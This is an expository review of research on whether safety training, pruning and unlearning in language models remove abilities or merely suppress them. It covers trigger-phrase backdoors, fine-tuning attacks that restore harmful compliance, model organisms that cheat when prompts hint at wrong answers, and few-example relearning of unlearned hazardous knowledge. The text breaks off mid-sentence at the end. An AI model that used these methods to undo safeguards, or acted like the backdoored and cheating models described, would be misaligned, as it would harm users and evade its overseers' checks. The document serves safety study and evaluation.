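Testing a model again after fine-tuning doesn't always reveal harmful behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they ended in a short trigger phrase. It complied with 4.2% of the plain requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would have judged the model almost as safe as the original.

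These models are now old, and later ones have had more safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more recent test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and one altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging, because a defence can look strong just because the attacker chose a poor learning rate.

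The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a reply complies and on how specific and convincing it is. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Without that condition, the search could favour settings that severely damage the model's general abilities. In one such run, Qwen3-8B's exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so its compliant answers would probably have been of little use. Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. In preliminary tests with fewer settings, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, which suggests that larger models are vulnerable too.

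None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training, gave the best result among the five hardened models, lowering the worst harm score by 0.12. But the TAR model's exam score was about 0.18 even before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Another method, CRL, kept the exam score intact and reduced the average harm from fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

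Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves and got much the same result. They tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and one of these, Booster, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still left a score of at least 0.82. A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless it states the modification budget used in the test. Booster could be useful to a company that limits and screens its customers' training data, but would do little to protect a model with public weights.

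The harm score measures how convincing a model's help is, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. *TamperBench* is therefore better evidence of whether a model refuses than of whether it has dangerous knowledge. It also leaves out defences that try to prevent a model from learning about a subject, such as filtering its pretraining data.

### Making suppression last

Developers often find a specific fault in a finished model and want to suppress it in a way that survives later training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied this with two model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known fault. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example by saying that a senior researcher favours it, the model tends to choose that option. The second has no such trigger.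 After the researchers trained it on code with security flaws, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to someone who was bored.

The main measure for the cheating model is the exploit rate, the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but changes to the planted wrong answer when given a hint. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone taught it to cheat and 70.3% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with hints and honest answers then reduced the rate to 5.9%.

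He and colleagues also tested a new method, PEARL, which builds on the finding that safety training is shallow. They save answers in which the model misbehaves, cut them off at random points, and have the model continue from there as well as from the beginning. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that end well, so the model practises recovering from a bad answer it has already begun. PEARL reduced the exploit rate to 2.0%.

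The researchers then tried to bring the cheating back with further training, either on examples of cheating or on 6,000 reasoning problems unrelated to it. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
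| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL's suppression lasted best, though training on 2,000 cheating examples still raised its rate about elevenfold. Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, so a developer could partly revive a fault while trying to improve something else. A version of ordinary fine-tuning that used recovery examples, an idea from Qi and colleagues' 2024 work, did no better than the plain version. Its rate was 8.4% after suppression and 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples. Giving the model written recoveries to copy apparently helped less than having it find its own.

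PEARL's advantage was larger for the model trained on insecure code. That model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time before suppression. Ordinary fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced this to 3.8%, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. With PEARL, the rate was 1.0% after suppression and stayed below 2% after the same retraining. Training on the unrelated reasoning problems did not revive the misaligned behaviour under any method.

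On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the effect of ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's. Both had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the rate was clearly lower with ordinary fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute this to the fault being narrow. When developers know the exact trigger, they can write training examples that target it, and practice at recovering from many kinds of bad answer adds less. That seems plausible, but ordinary fine-tuning used the same targeted examples on GPT-OSS-20B and did worse than PEARL, so the choice of model must matter too.

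It's less clear that the faults revived in the strict sense of returning with less training than it took to install them. The original GPT-OSS-20B reached an exploit rate of 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, mostly of cheating. The suppressed models reached at most 36.3% with the same number, although other settings may have differed. The comparison for insecure code is more direct, and used a different judging model. Training on 18,000 examples raised the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 1.4% to 30.3%, but raised the rate of the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning only from 8.3% to 13.3%. Even this weaker suppression seems to have left some lasting resistance. With only 500 examples, the judging models disagreed about whether the original or the suppressed model was worse.

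The study covers only two kinds of fault, and the researchers had installed both shortly before suppressing them. Both are also propensities rather than knowledge. A model needs no special knowledge to pick the option a hint points to, so a method that stops it from doing so may work less well on knowledge built up over trillions of words of pretraining.

### Whether the change is only superficial

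Some evidence suggests that safety training meaningfully changes a model's internals, even though a few steps of fine-tuning can undo it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks, one of which was refusing harmful requests. In a late layer, the activations before and after refusal training had a cosine similarity of 0.98, which suggests very little change. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder to sort the same activations into features, and the similarity of the features was only 0.71. Fine-tuning can therefore alter many of the features that researchers use to interpret a model even when the raw activations barely change.

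The lower figure probably overstates the change. The autoencoder learned its features from the original model and sets each one to zero below a threshold, so a small shift in activations can switch a feature on or off. Chopra also concludes that refusal training disturbs earlier layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do. One of the paper's measures supports this, but the feature similarities in the early layer were almost the same for refusals (0.90) as for mathematics (0.89). The study used one small model and no repeated runs, so the question remains open.

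Experiments that change a model's weights give better evidence. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a small, separable set of weights, even though refusals stay easy to remove. *TamperBench* adds a hint from deliberate attacks, after which the standard version of Qwen3-4B had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the version that had only been through pretraining. The standard version refused more often, and its harmful answers were of lower quality. The difference was reversed in the Llama 3 family, so the pattern does not hold for all models.

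A change can be widespread and still be easy to reverse. DPO moves a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and fine-tuning can adjust all of them at every step, so spreading a safeguard across the network doesn't make it proportionally harder to remove. The similarity scores that researchers use to describe the depth of a change don't measure how hard it is to undo. Chopra's figures of 0.98 and 0.71 come from the same model after the same training, and neither shows whether ten harmful examples would be enough to make it comply.

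## What pruning removes and what comes back

An ability may survive the pruning of weights that served it, although pruning looks more final than safety training because a weight set to zero no longer contributes to any calculation. Other weights may already do the same job, or may learn it with a little training. An ability can also fail while its main parts are intact, as in the pruned GPT-2 whose name-copying heads favoured the wrong name. The number of zeros in a model is therefore poor evidence of which abilities it could regain.

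### Pruning a skill on purpose

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used pruning as a removal method. They wanted models to lose the ability to predict computer code and keep their ability with other text, so they scored each neuron *n* by how much more it mattered for code:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

*I* is the neuron's importance for a set of texts, usually its mean absolute activation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, while one that averages 0.6 on code and 1.2 on other text scores about 0.5. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated. They pruned in steps because a backup part of the model often takes over when another part is removed.

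The pruning was only partly selective. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT, reducing next-word accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on other text by about 20%. When the loss on other text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%.

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that such pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to suppress it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, which they thought would take too many resources. The pruned models became bad at code, but either suppression or removal could explain that. They also suggest that a model might lose its ability to handle the format of coding prompts but keep its knowledge of programming.

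Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did retrain after pruning, but with smaller models and a narrower skill. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and pruned the half with the largest differences. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real names it finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining brought the score back to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

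Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held about 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and a middle layer held the most, with 20%. The neurons that became responsive to place names had often responded to related words before. One had responded most strongly to a mixture that included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the five words it responded to most strongly included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". An auditor who checked only that the pruned neurons were still inactive would have missed these changes.

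The experiment is weaker evidence of revival, though, than the jump from 0.034 to 0.915 suggests. DistilBERT originally learned the labelling task in three epochs, so two more epochs on the same 15,000 or so sentences amounts to two-thirds of its original training. Lo and colleagues didn't compare it with a model that had lost as many neurons but never learned the task. Such a model might also have learned the task quickly from what DistilBERT knew about language. In addition, the ranking didn't always find the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The study does show that a model can lose half its neurons, including those most responsive to a concept, and still regain the skill using others.

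A pruned model can regain a skill without regaining its original internal structure. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained models damaged in several ways and compared their internal representations with those of the original models. When the damage came from further training or from storing the weights less precisely, the representations tended to become more like the original ones as performance recovered. After pruning, they found clear cases in which performance recovered while similarity stagnated or fell. An auditor therefore can't rule out recovery in a pruned model by showing that its internal representations still differ from the original model's.

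### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues made a much finer cut. They pruned single weights instead of whole neurons, and chose them by their effect on harmful answers. For a harmful request and answer *x*, the loss *L*(*x*) is −log *p*, with *p* now the probability of the harmful answer. Each weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* gets a signed importance score, averaged over many such pairs:

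$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right]$$

The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*W<sub>ij</sub>*, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, and zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less probable. Zeroing a weight with a score of +0.1 would make the harmful answer more probable, so the researchers did not prune such weights. A method that ignored the sign would have treated the two weights as equally good candidates for pruning.

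Some weights that help to produce harmful answers also help with everything else. To protect these, the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because any weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks was worth keeping. They then pruned

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) - S^{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

where the first set is the top fraction *q* of weights for harmful answers, the second is the top fraction *p* for harmless tasks, and the minus sign takes out any weight that is in both.

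This left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Zeroing them sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In an especially hard test, the researchers disabled the models' refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific the answers were, Llama's average fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Two of the three models therefore kept a good deal of harmful ability even before any retraining. Many of the pruned models' answers in this test were repetitive nonsense.

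The choice of weights mattered far more than their number. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and in the same parts of the model, almost nothing changed. The targeted pruning left most general abilities largely intact but made the models overcautious. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3% before pruning.

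The effect also carried over from one kind of harm to another. The researchers selected weights using only answers about malware, after excluding prompts that overlapped with the category they would test. Pruning these weights also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Facts about malware don't help a model write hate speech, so the pruned weights probably support something common to harmful answers rather than knowledge about any one subject. But a model that keeps only these weights collapses, because writing a harmful answer also requires the general language ability that the other weights provide.

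Factual knowledge was harder to remove separately. When the researchers applied the same method to the weights behind answers to 1,000 trivia questions, they could not reduce trivia accuracy in any of the three models without a roughly proportional loss in the ability to write harmful answers. They suggest that recalling facts depends on weights that many other abilities share. Pruning away what a model knows about pathogens may therefore be harder than stopping it from writing harmful answers. However, trivia covers many subjects, and knowledge of a single narrow subject might be easier to isolate.

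Even for harmful answers, separation seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. OLMo-3-7B is an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. With refusals disabled and a loss of at most 10 percentage points on trivia, pruning could reduce harmful answers by 38.5% in the version that had learned only from example answers, and by 94.1% after preference training. Size matters too, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no useful separation.

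### What thirty examples restored

The pruned models kept much of their knowledge about harm. When the pruned Llama model was asked why a request was dangerous, and was given the first words of an explanation so that it wouldn't refuse, its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests and answers, using the learning rate that restored the most harmful behaviour, and this largely brought the harmful answers back.

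The pruned models' answers were often less useful than they looked. Another AI model judged how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unpruned models given the same fine-tuning and the opening words of an answer had a median score of 9. The pruned models scored lower, and more of their answers fell between 1 and 4. Asked for a tool that generates fake business reviews, for example, the unpruned Llama model wrote a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The automatic scorer used in the other tests gave these answers 0.95 and 0.81, which greatly understates the difference.

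As with model A, 30 examples can't account for answers across several kinds of harm, so the pruning had mainly suppressed the ability. The part that did not return is harder to interpret, because pruning may have destroyed something the models need to fill in the details, or 30 examples may have been too few to rebuild what it had disrupted. Fine-tuning on 300 or 3,000 examples would help distinguish these explanations, since a gap caused by too few examples should shrink as more are added.

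Pruning gave some protection against accidental weakening. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the harmless set of instructions from the previous section, the pruned Llama model had a harm score of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for the unpruned one. The difference was much smaller for the largest Qwen model, which scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models and don't consider it a defence ready for use.

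### Answers that drop a few places

Developers who prune a model to save money can suppress abilities without targeting them. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) considered whether compression leaves knowledge "forgotten", so that the model has to learn it again, or "displaced", so that a better prompt can still reach it. In its experiments, prompting restored performance at least as well as retraining with LoRA, which suggests that the knowledge was displaced.

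Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to the same questions before and after pruning. They zeroed half of the weights in its prunable layers and tested it in nine languages, with 200 questions in each. The model had to write the answer itself in one test and pick it from four options in another. After pruning, it needed to see the options to answer many of the questions it had previously got right in both tests. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

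The pruned model usually still ranked the right answers to such questions near the top. At each step, a language model ranks every possible next token, and in this test it always wrote the top one. After pruning, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model ranked the first token of the right answer third.

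A tester who checks only the model's top answer will miss these cases. After pruning, the share of questions for which that answer was correct fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when Wen and colleagues drew ten answers at random from the pruned model's probabilities, at least one was right for 56.3% of the questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Ten attempts give any model more chances, so they also compared how many failures sampling recovered. It recovered about 31% of the pruned model's failures and about 20% of the original's, which suggests that pruning had added many near misses. A user would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten.

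One worked example in the prompt also helped. The table gives the accuracy lost to pruning, in percentage points, with and without it.

| Language | Loss without an example | Loss with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Much of what pruning had taken from Arabic, Russian and Swahili was dormant, since sampling recovered it without any change to the weights. There are signs of real loss in Bengali and Telugu, where sampling recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures in each language, compared with 59% in Swahili. But these failures include questions that the original model also got wrong, so it may never have had some of this knowledge. The tokenizer also splits some scripts into many small pieces, which makes a random sample less likely to get a whole answer right.

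The smaller Qwen3 models give better evidence of loss. Below 8 billion parameters, pruning damaged their ability to choose the right option at least as much as their ability to write it, so showing them the answer no longer helped much. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters lost at most 2% on multiple choice. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly, but they didn't test this. Size alone evidently doesn't explain the difference, because Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost far more in open answers than in multiple choice.

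Each of these questions came with a passage that its answer was based on. The experiment therefore tests whether a pruned model can still find and state an answer in text it is given, and provides little evidence about whether facts stored in the weights survive. To test for dangerous knowledge, an auditor would have to repeat the comparison without the passages.

### Failures that hide an ability, and losses that last

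A pruned model can also reach the right answer but fail to finish its response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it had originally solved. Raising the share of weights pruned from 50% to 60% increased the rate of unfinished responses from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the rate of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished responses contained the right answer, typically in the first seventh of the text, but the model kept writing, repeating or reconsidering what it had written.

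Quadrupling these models' output limit hardly improved their accuracy. Adding a fixed vector to their activations to push them towards committing to an answer did improve it, without changing the weights. Heavier pruning did deeper damage. Given the original model's reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights pruned assigned the stopping marker a probability above 0.9 at the point where it should stop. With 70% pruned, the probability was about 0.04.

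Pruning can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, which can make it look more ignorant than it is. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned whole attention heads and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 30% removed, its score on an instruction-following test had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and with 50% removed the model still had more than half its original accuracy on them. Retraining on general instructions also tended to help more than retraining on the study's mathematics problems, even when the test was mathematics, though the gains were small. A pruned model that gives a useless reply to a question about toxins may therefore have lost more of its ability to follow instructions than its knowledge of chemistry. An auditor could check this by fine-tuning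 the model on harmless instructions and asking the question again.

Some of what pruning removes comes back less readily. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on school mathematics problems with solutions generated by the unpruned model. This is close to the best case for recovery, because the training and test problems are of the same kind.

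| Model | Unpruned | Pruned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

The Llama model had scored 0.9% before the fine-tuning, so it regained a lot, but a large gap remained. Part of that gap was in basic arithmetic, where the pruned models made more mistakes on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. A single digit is enough to answer these, so rambling or failing to stop can't explain the errors. Removing whole layers also shortens the chain of calculations behind each token, and training the other layers may not fully make up for that.

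Shrestha and colleagues found similar deficits in a public model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. But that model's developers reported stronger results after several further rounds of training, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible. Their results are the best evidence here that restoring an ability after pruning can take a lot of training. They are less useful as an example for safety work, because the pruning also seriously damaged ordinary mathematics and coding. Without a reference model of the same reduced size that had never learned arithmetic, we can't tell how close the pruning came to removing that ability.

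The amount a developer prunes only roughly predicts what fine-tuning will restore. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that lightly pruned mathematics and coding models often recovered best, but a small coding model did better after losing 10% or 15% than after losing 5%. Pruning can also make a model more dangerous. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) showed that somebody can build a model that looks harmless until a user prunes it, so a pruned version needs its own audit.

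## Unlearned knowledge compared with knowledge never learned

Developers use unlearning to try to make a model equivalent to one that never learned a dangerous subject, without paying to train a new model from scratch. Unlearning can lower the model's test scores on that subject to the level of guessing, but fine-tuning on a handful of examples may then restore most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. In contrast, models whose developers kept the subject out of pretraining have resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

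### Two ways to unlearn

Most methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains what the model should keep. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activations that the forget set produces. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the quantity it minimises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_u}\,\|h_w(x_u) - c\,r\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\|h_w(x_r) - h_{w_0}(x_r)\|^2$$

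*h<sub>w</sub>(x)* stands for the activations at one chosen layer, with *w* the current weights and *w*<sub>0</sub> the original ones. The vector *r* is a random direction chosen once, *c* sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the activations for forget text *x<sub>u</sub>* towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps those for retain text *x<sub>r</sub>* near their original values. For example, the first term might pull the activations for a passage about viruses from (3, 1) towards (−4, 5).

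To save memory, researchers often change only some of the weights in three neighbouring layers, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues did in *Beyond forgetting* (2026). The later layers then receive scrambled input, but their weights and any facts stored in them stay the same.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) works on the probabilities of answers instead. The simplest way to lower these is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse, but its loss has no lower limit and the model can end up producing nonsense. NPO avoids this by comparing an unwanted answer's current probability with its original one:

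$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{w_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO pushes down the log of the unwanted answer's probability with a strength of 2ρ<sup>β</sup>/(1 + ρ<sup>β</sup>), where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With β set to 1, the strength is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly. Like refusal training, NPO therefore has little further effect once the unwanted answers are improbable.

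Choi and colleagues tried to make such methods more durable by updating each weight matrix as a whole at each training step, instead of entry by entry. Less knowledge came back in their relearning tests.

### Five texts, sometimes on the wrong subject

Dang and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity together in Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their method closely resembled RMU but added a fixed random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. They tested the model on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but fairly harmless in itself. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model with LoRA on five texts from one of the two forget sets.

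| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After five biology texts | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After five cybersecurity texts | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Five texts about cybersecurity can't have taught the model biology, so much of the biology must still have been in the weights, as with model A. The researchers had unlearned both subjects in the same training run, which may be why undoing the disturbance for one subject largely undid it for the other. Biology texts were less effective at restoring cybersecurity, recovering just under half of the lost score. Small numbers of general biology papers from outside the forget set also brought the biology back.

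O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that knew no biology could therefore score well above the unlearned model's 26.8%, which suggests that unlearning also disrupted how the model handled the questions. Some of the rise to 59.0% may come from the model regaining ordinary exam technique, but the part above 46% probably does not.

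Dang and colleagues also restored the knowledge without further training. They used the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations as the direction in which unlearning had shifted them. Removing that direction from the unlearned model raised its biology score to 62.8%. This requires the original model, so it would be of little use to an outsider, but a developer could do it as a check. The researchers accept that their method may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

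Some versions of the method seemed more resistant to fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, the model's biology score was only 25.3% after fine-tuning on five biology texts. But the same fine-tuning cut its score on MMLU, the broad exam, from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it may have failed to restore the biology knowledge because it damaged the model. Editing out the unlearning direction also brought this version's biology score back to 62.8%.

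Two other attempts to restore the knowledge failed. An optimised string of more than 100 tokens, placed before each question, raised the random-vector model's biology score only to 30.1%. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. Wikipedia text had also been the retain set, so unlearning had left the model's activations on it almost unchanged, and more training on it may have done little to change the part that unlearning had disturbed.

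Wikipedia text is sometimes more effective. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on it quickly undid the protection from circuit breaking, which also scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. They trained for much longer than Dang and colleagues, so the amount of data may matter as much as the method.

### Harmless data in the same sentence form

Data about other people can restore a forgotten name if the sentences have the right form. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned all the answers and made it unlearn ten of the authors, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the ten authors' full names.

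The first dataset had other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second had questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. Only the first dataset contained the forgotten names, yet the second restored more of them under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first dataset restored no names, while the second restored names in only a few steps. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but the second dataset could restore them all.

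Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. The template is nearly the same in every answer, so unlearning suppresses it more strongly than any one name. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the template, and the model then produces the forgotten name after it. As with safety training, much of the change from unlearning is in how the answer begins.

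Varying the wording before unlearning helped, as it should if this explanation is right. The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set, and after 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased version, the same-form data no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors. However, the paraphrasing was designed to defeat this particular dataset, and other data might still revive the names.

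Earlier researchers had concluded that relearning depends mainly on how close the new data is in topic to the unlearned material. Yoon and colleagues found that the larger datasets in that comparison had also received more training steps. With equal steps, loosely related text often did nearly as well as closely related text, and "lorem ipsum" filler also did nearly as well in a test about Harry Potter. These comparisons measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the recovery may have been of phrasing rather than facts. The TOFU test is stricter because it requires the exact name.

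A company that sells fine-tuning would miss data of this kind if it screened customers' data by topic. Yoon and colleagues also found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights, so an auditor who tests only full training, which takes more compute, could underestimate the risk.

### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights directly in networks small enough to interpret. Each two-layer network learned a logical formula, such as "inputs 1 to 4 are all on, or inputs 5 to 8 are all on". The researchers treated each group of inputs, called a clause, as one piece of knowledge.

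The researchers erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent reversed the training on it. The task-vector method measured how extra training on the clause changed the weights, then subtracted that change from the original network. Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. The researchers then trained the resulting networks for up to 60 epochs and counted a clause as recovered when the network detected it 80% of the time.

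| Erasure method | Median epochs to recover, trained on the erased clause | Runs that recovered when trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation into a new network | 17 | 0% |

In these runs the clauses shared no inputs. When some inputs belonged to more than one clause, the figures in the last column rose to 83%, 100% and 6%.

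Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely moved the weights, so a random nudge might have been enough to bring the clause back. To test this, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights that encode a clause. One, *d*<sub>0</sub>, leads from the erased network back to the original, and the other, *d<sub>f</sub>*, is what the later training did. They then calculated the fraction of *d<sub>f</sub>* that runs parallel to *d*<sub>0</sub>:

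$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

Suppose erasure lowered four weights from 2 to 1.5. The fraction is 1 if later training raises each weight by 0.1, and 0 if it raises two and lowers two by that amount. Random changes to clauses of four to eight inputs would give an average of about 0.3 to 0.4. When clauses were erased with a task vector and the networks were then trained on unrelated clauses, the measured averages were between 0.96 and 1. Gradient ascent gave less consistent results, with averages of 0.98 or 0.99 for erased clauses but as low as 0.77 for clauses that had not been erased.

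The weights therefore moved along the path of the erasure, which is strong evidence against random drift. The fraction doesn't show whether they moved backward or further forward, but the clause returned, which indicates that they mostly moved back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that different clauses share features, so improving the network on some of them also restores the encoding of the others.

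The reversal may be more exact in these small networks than it would be in a language model. The inputs in a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training will change their weights by similar amounts, and this alone would make the two changes nearly parallel. Weights in a language model are much less interchangeable. The experiment shows how unrelated training can undo an erasure, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in large models.

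### The same outputs from different weights

Distillation held up best in the small networks, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found much the same in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until their probabilities were almost identical.

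No test of outputs could have told these two models apart. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a network with random starting weights to reproduce the same probabilities, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when models had to forget multiplication and division. This is a very clean comparison of models A and B, though the models tested were very small.

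A developer won't normally have a model that never learned the material, so Lee and colleagues also used unlearned models as teachers. The new network copied the teacher's behavior but acquired little of what the teacher had suppressed. In some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the result depends on the teacher. RMU had removed arithmetic less cleanly than another method, and networks distilled from RMU-trained models were less resistant to relearning.

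Training a new network from random weights is expensive. The researchers' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

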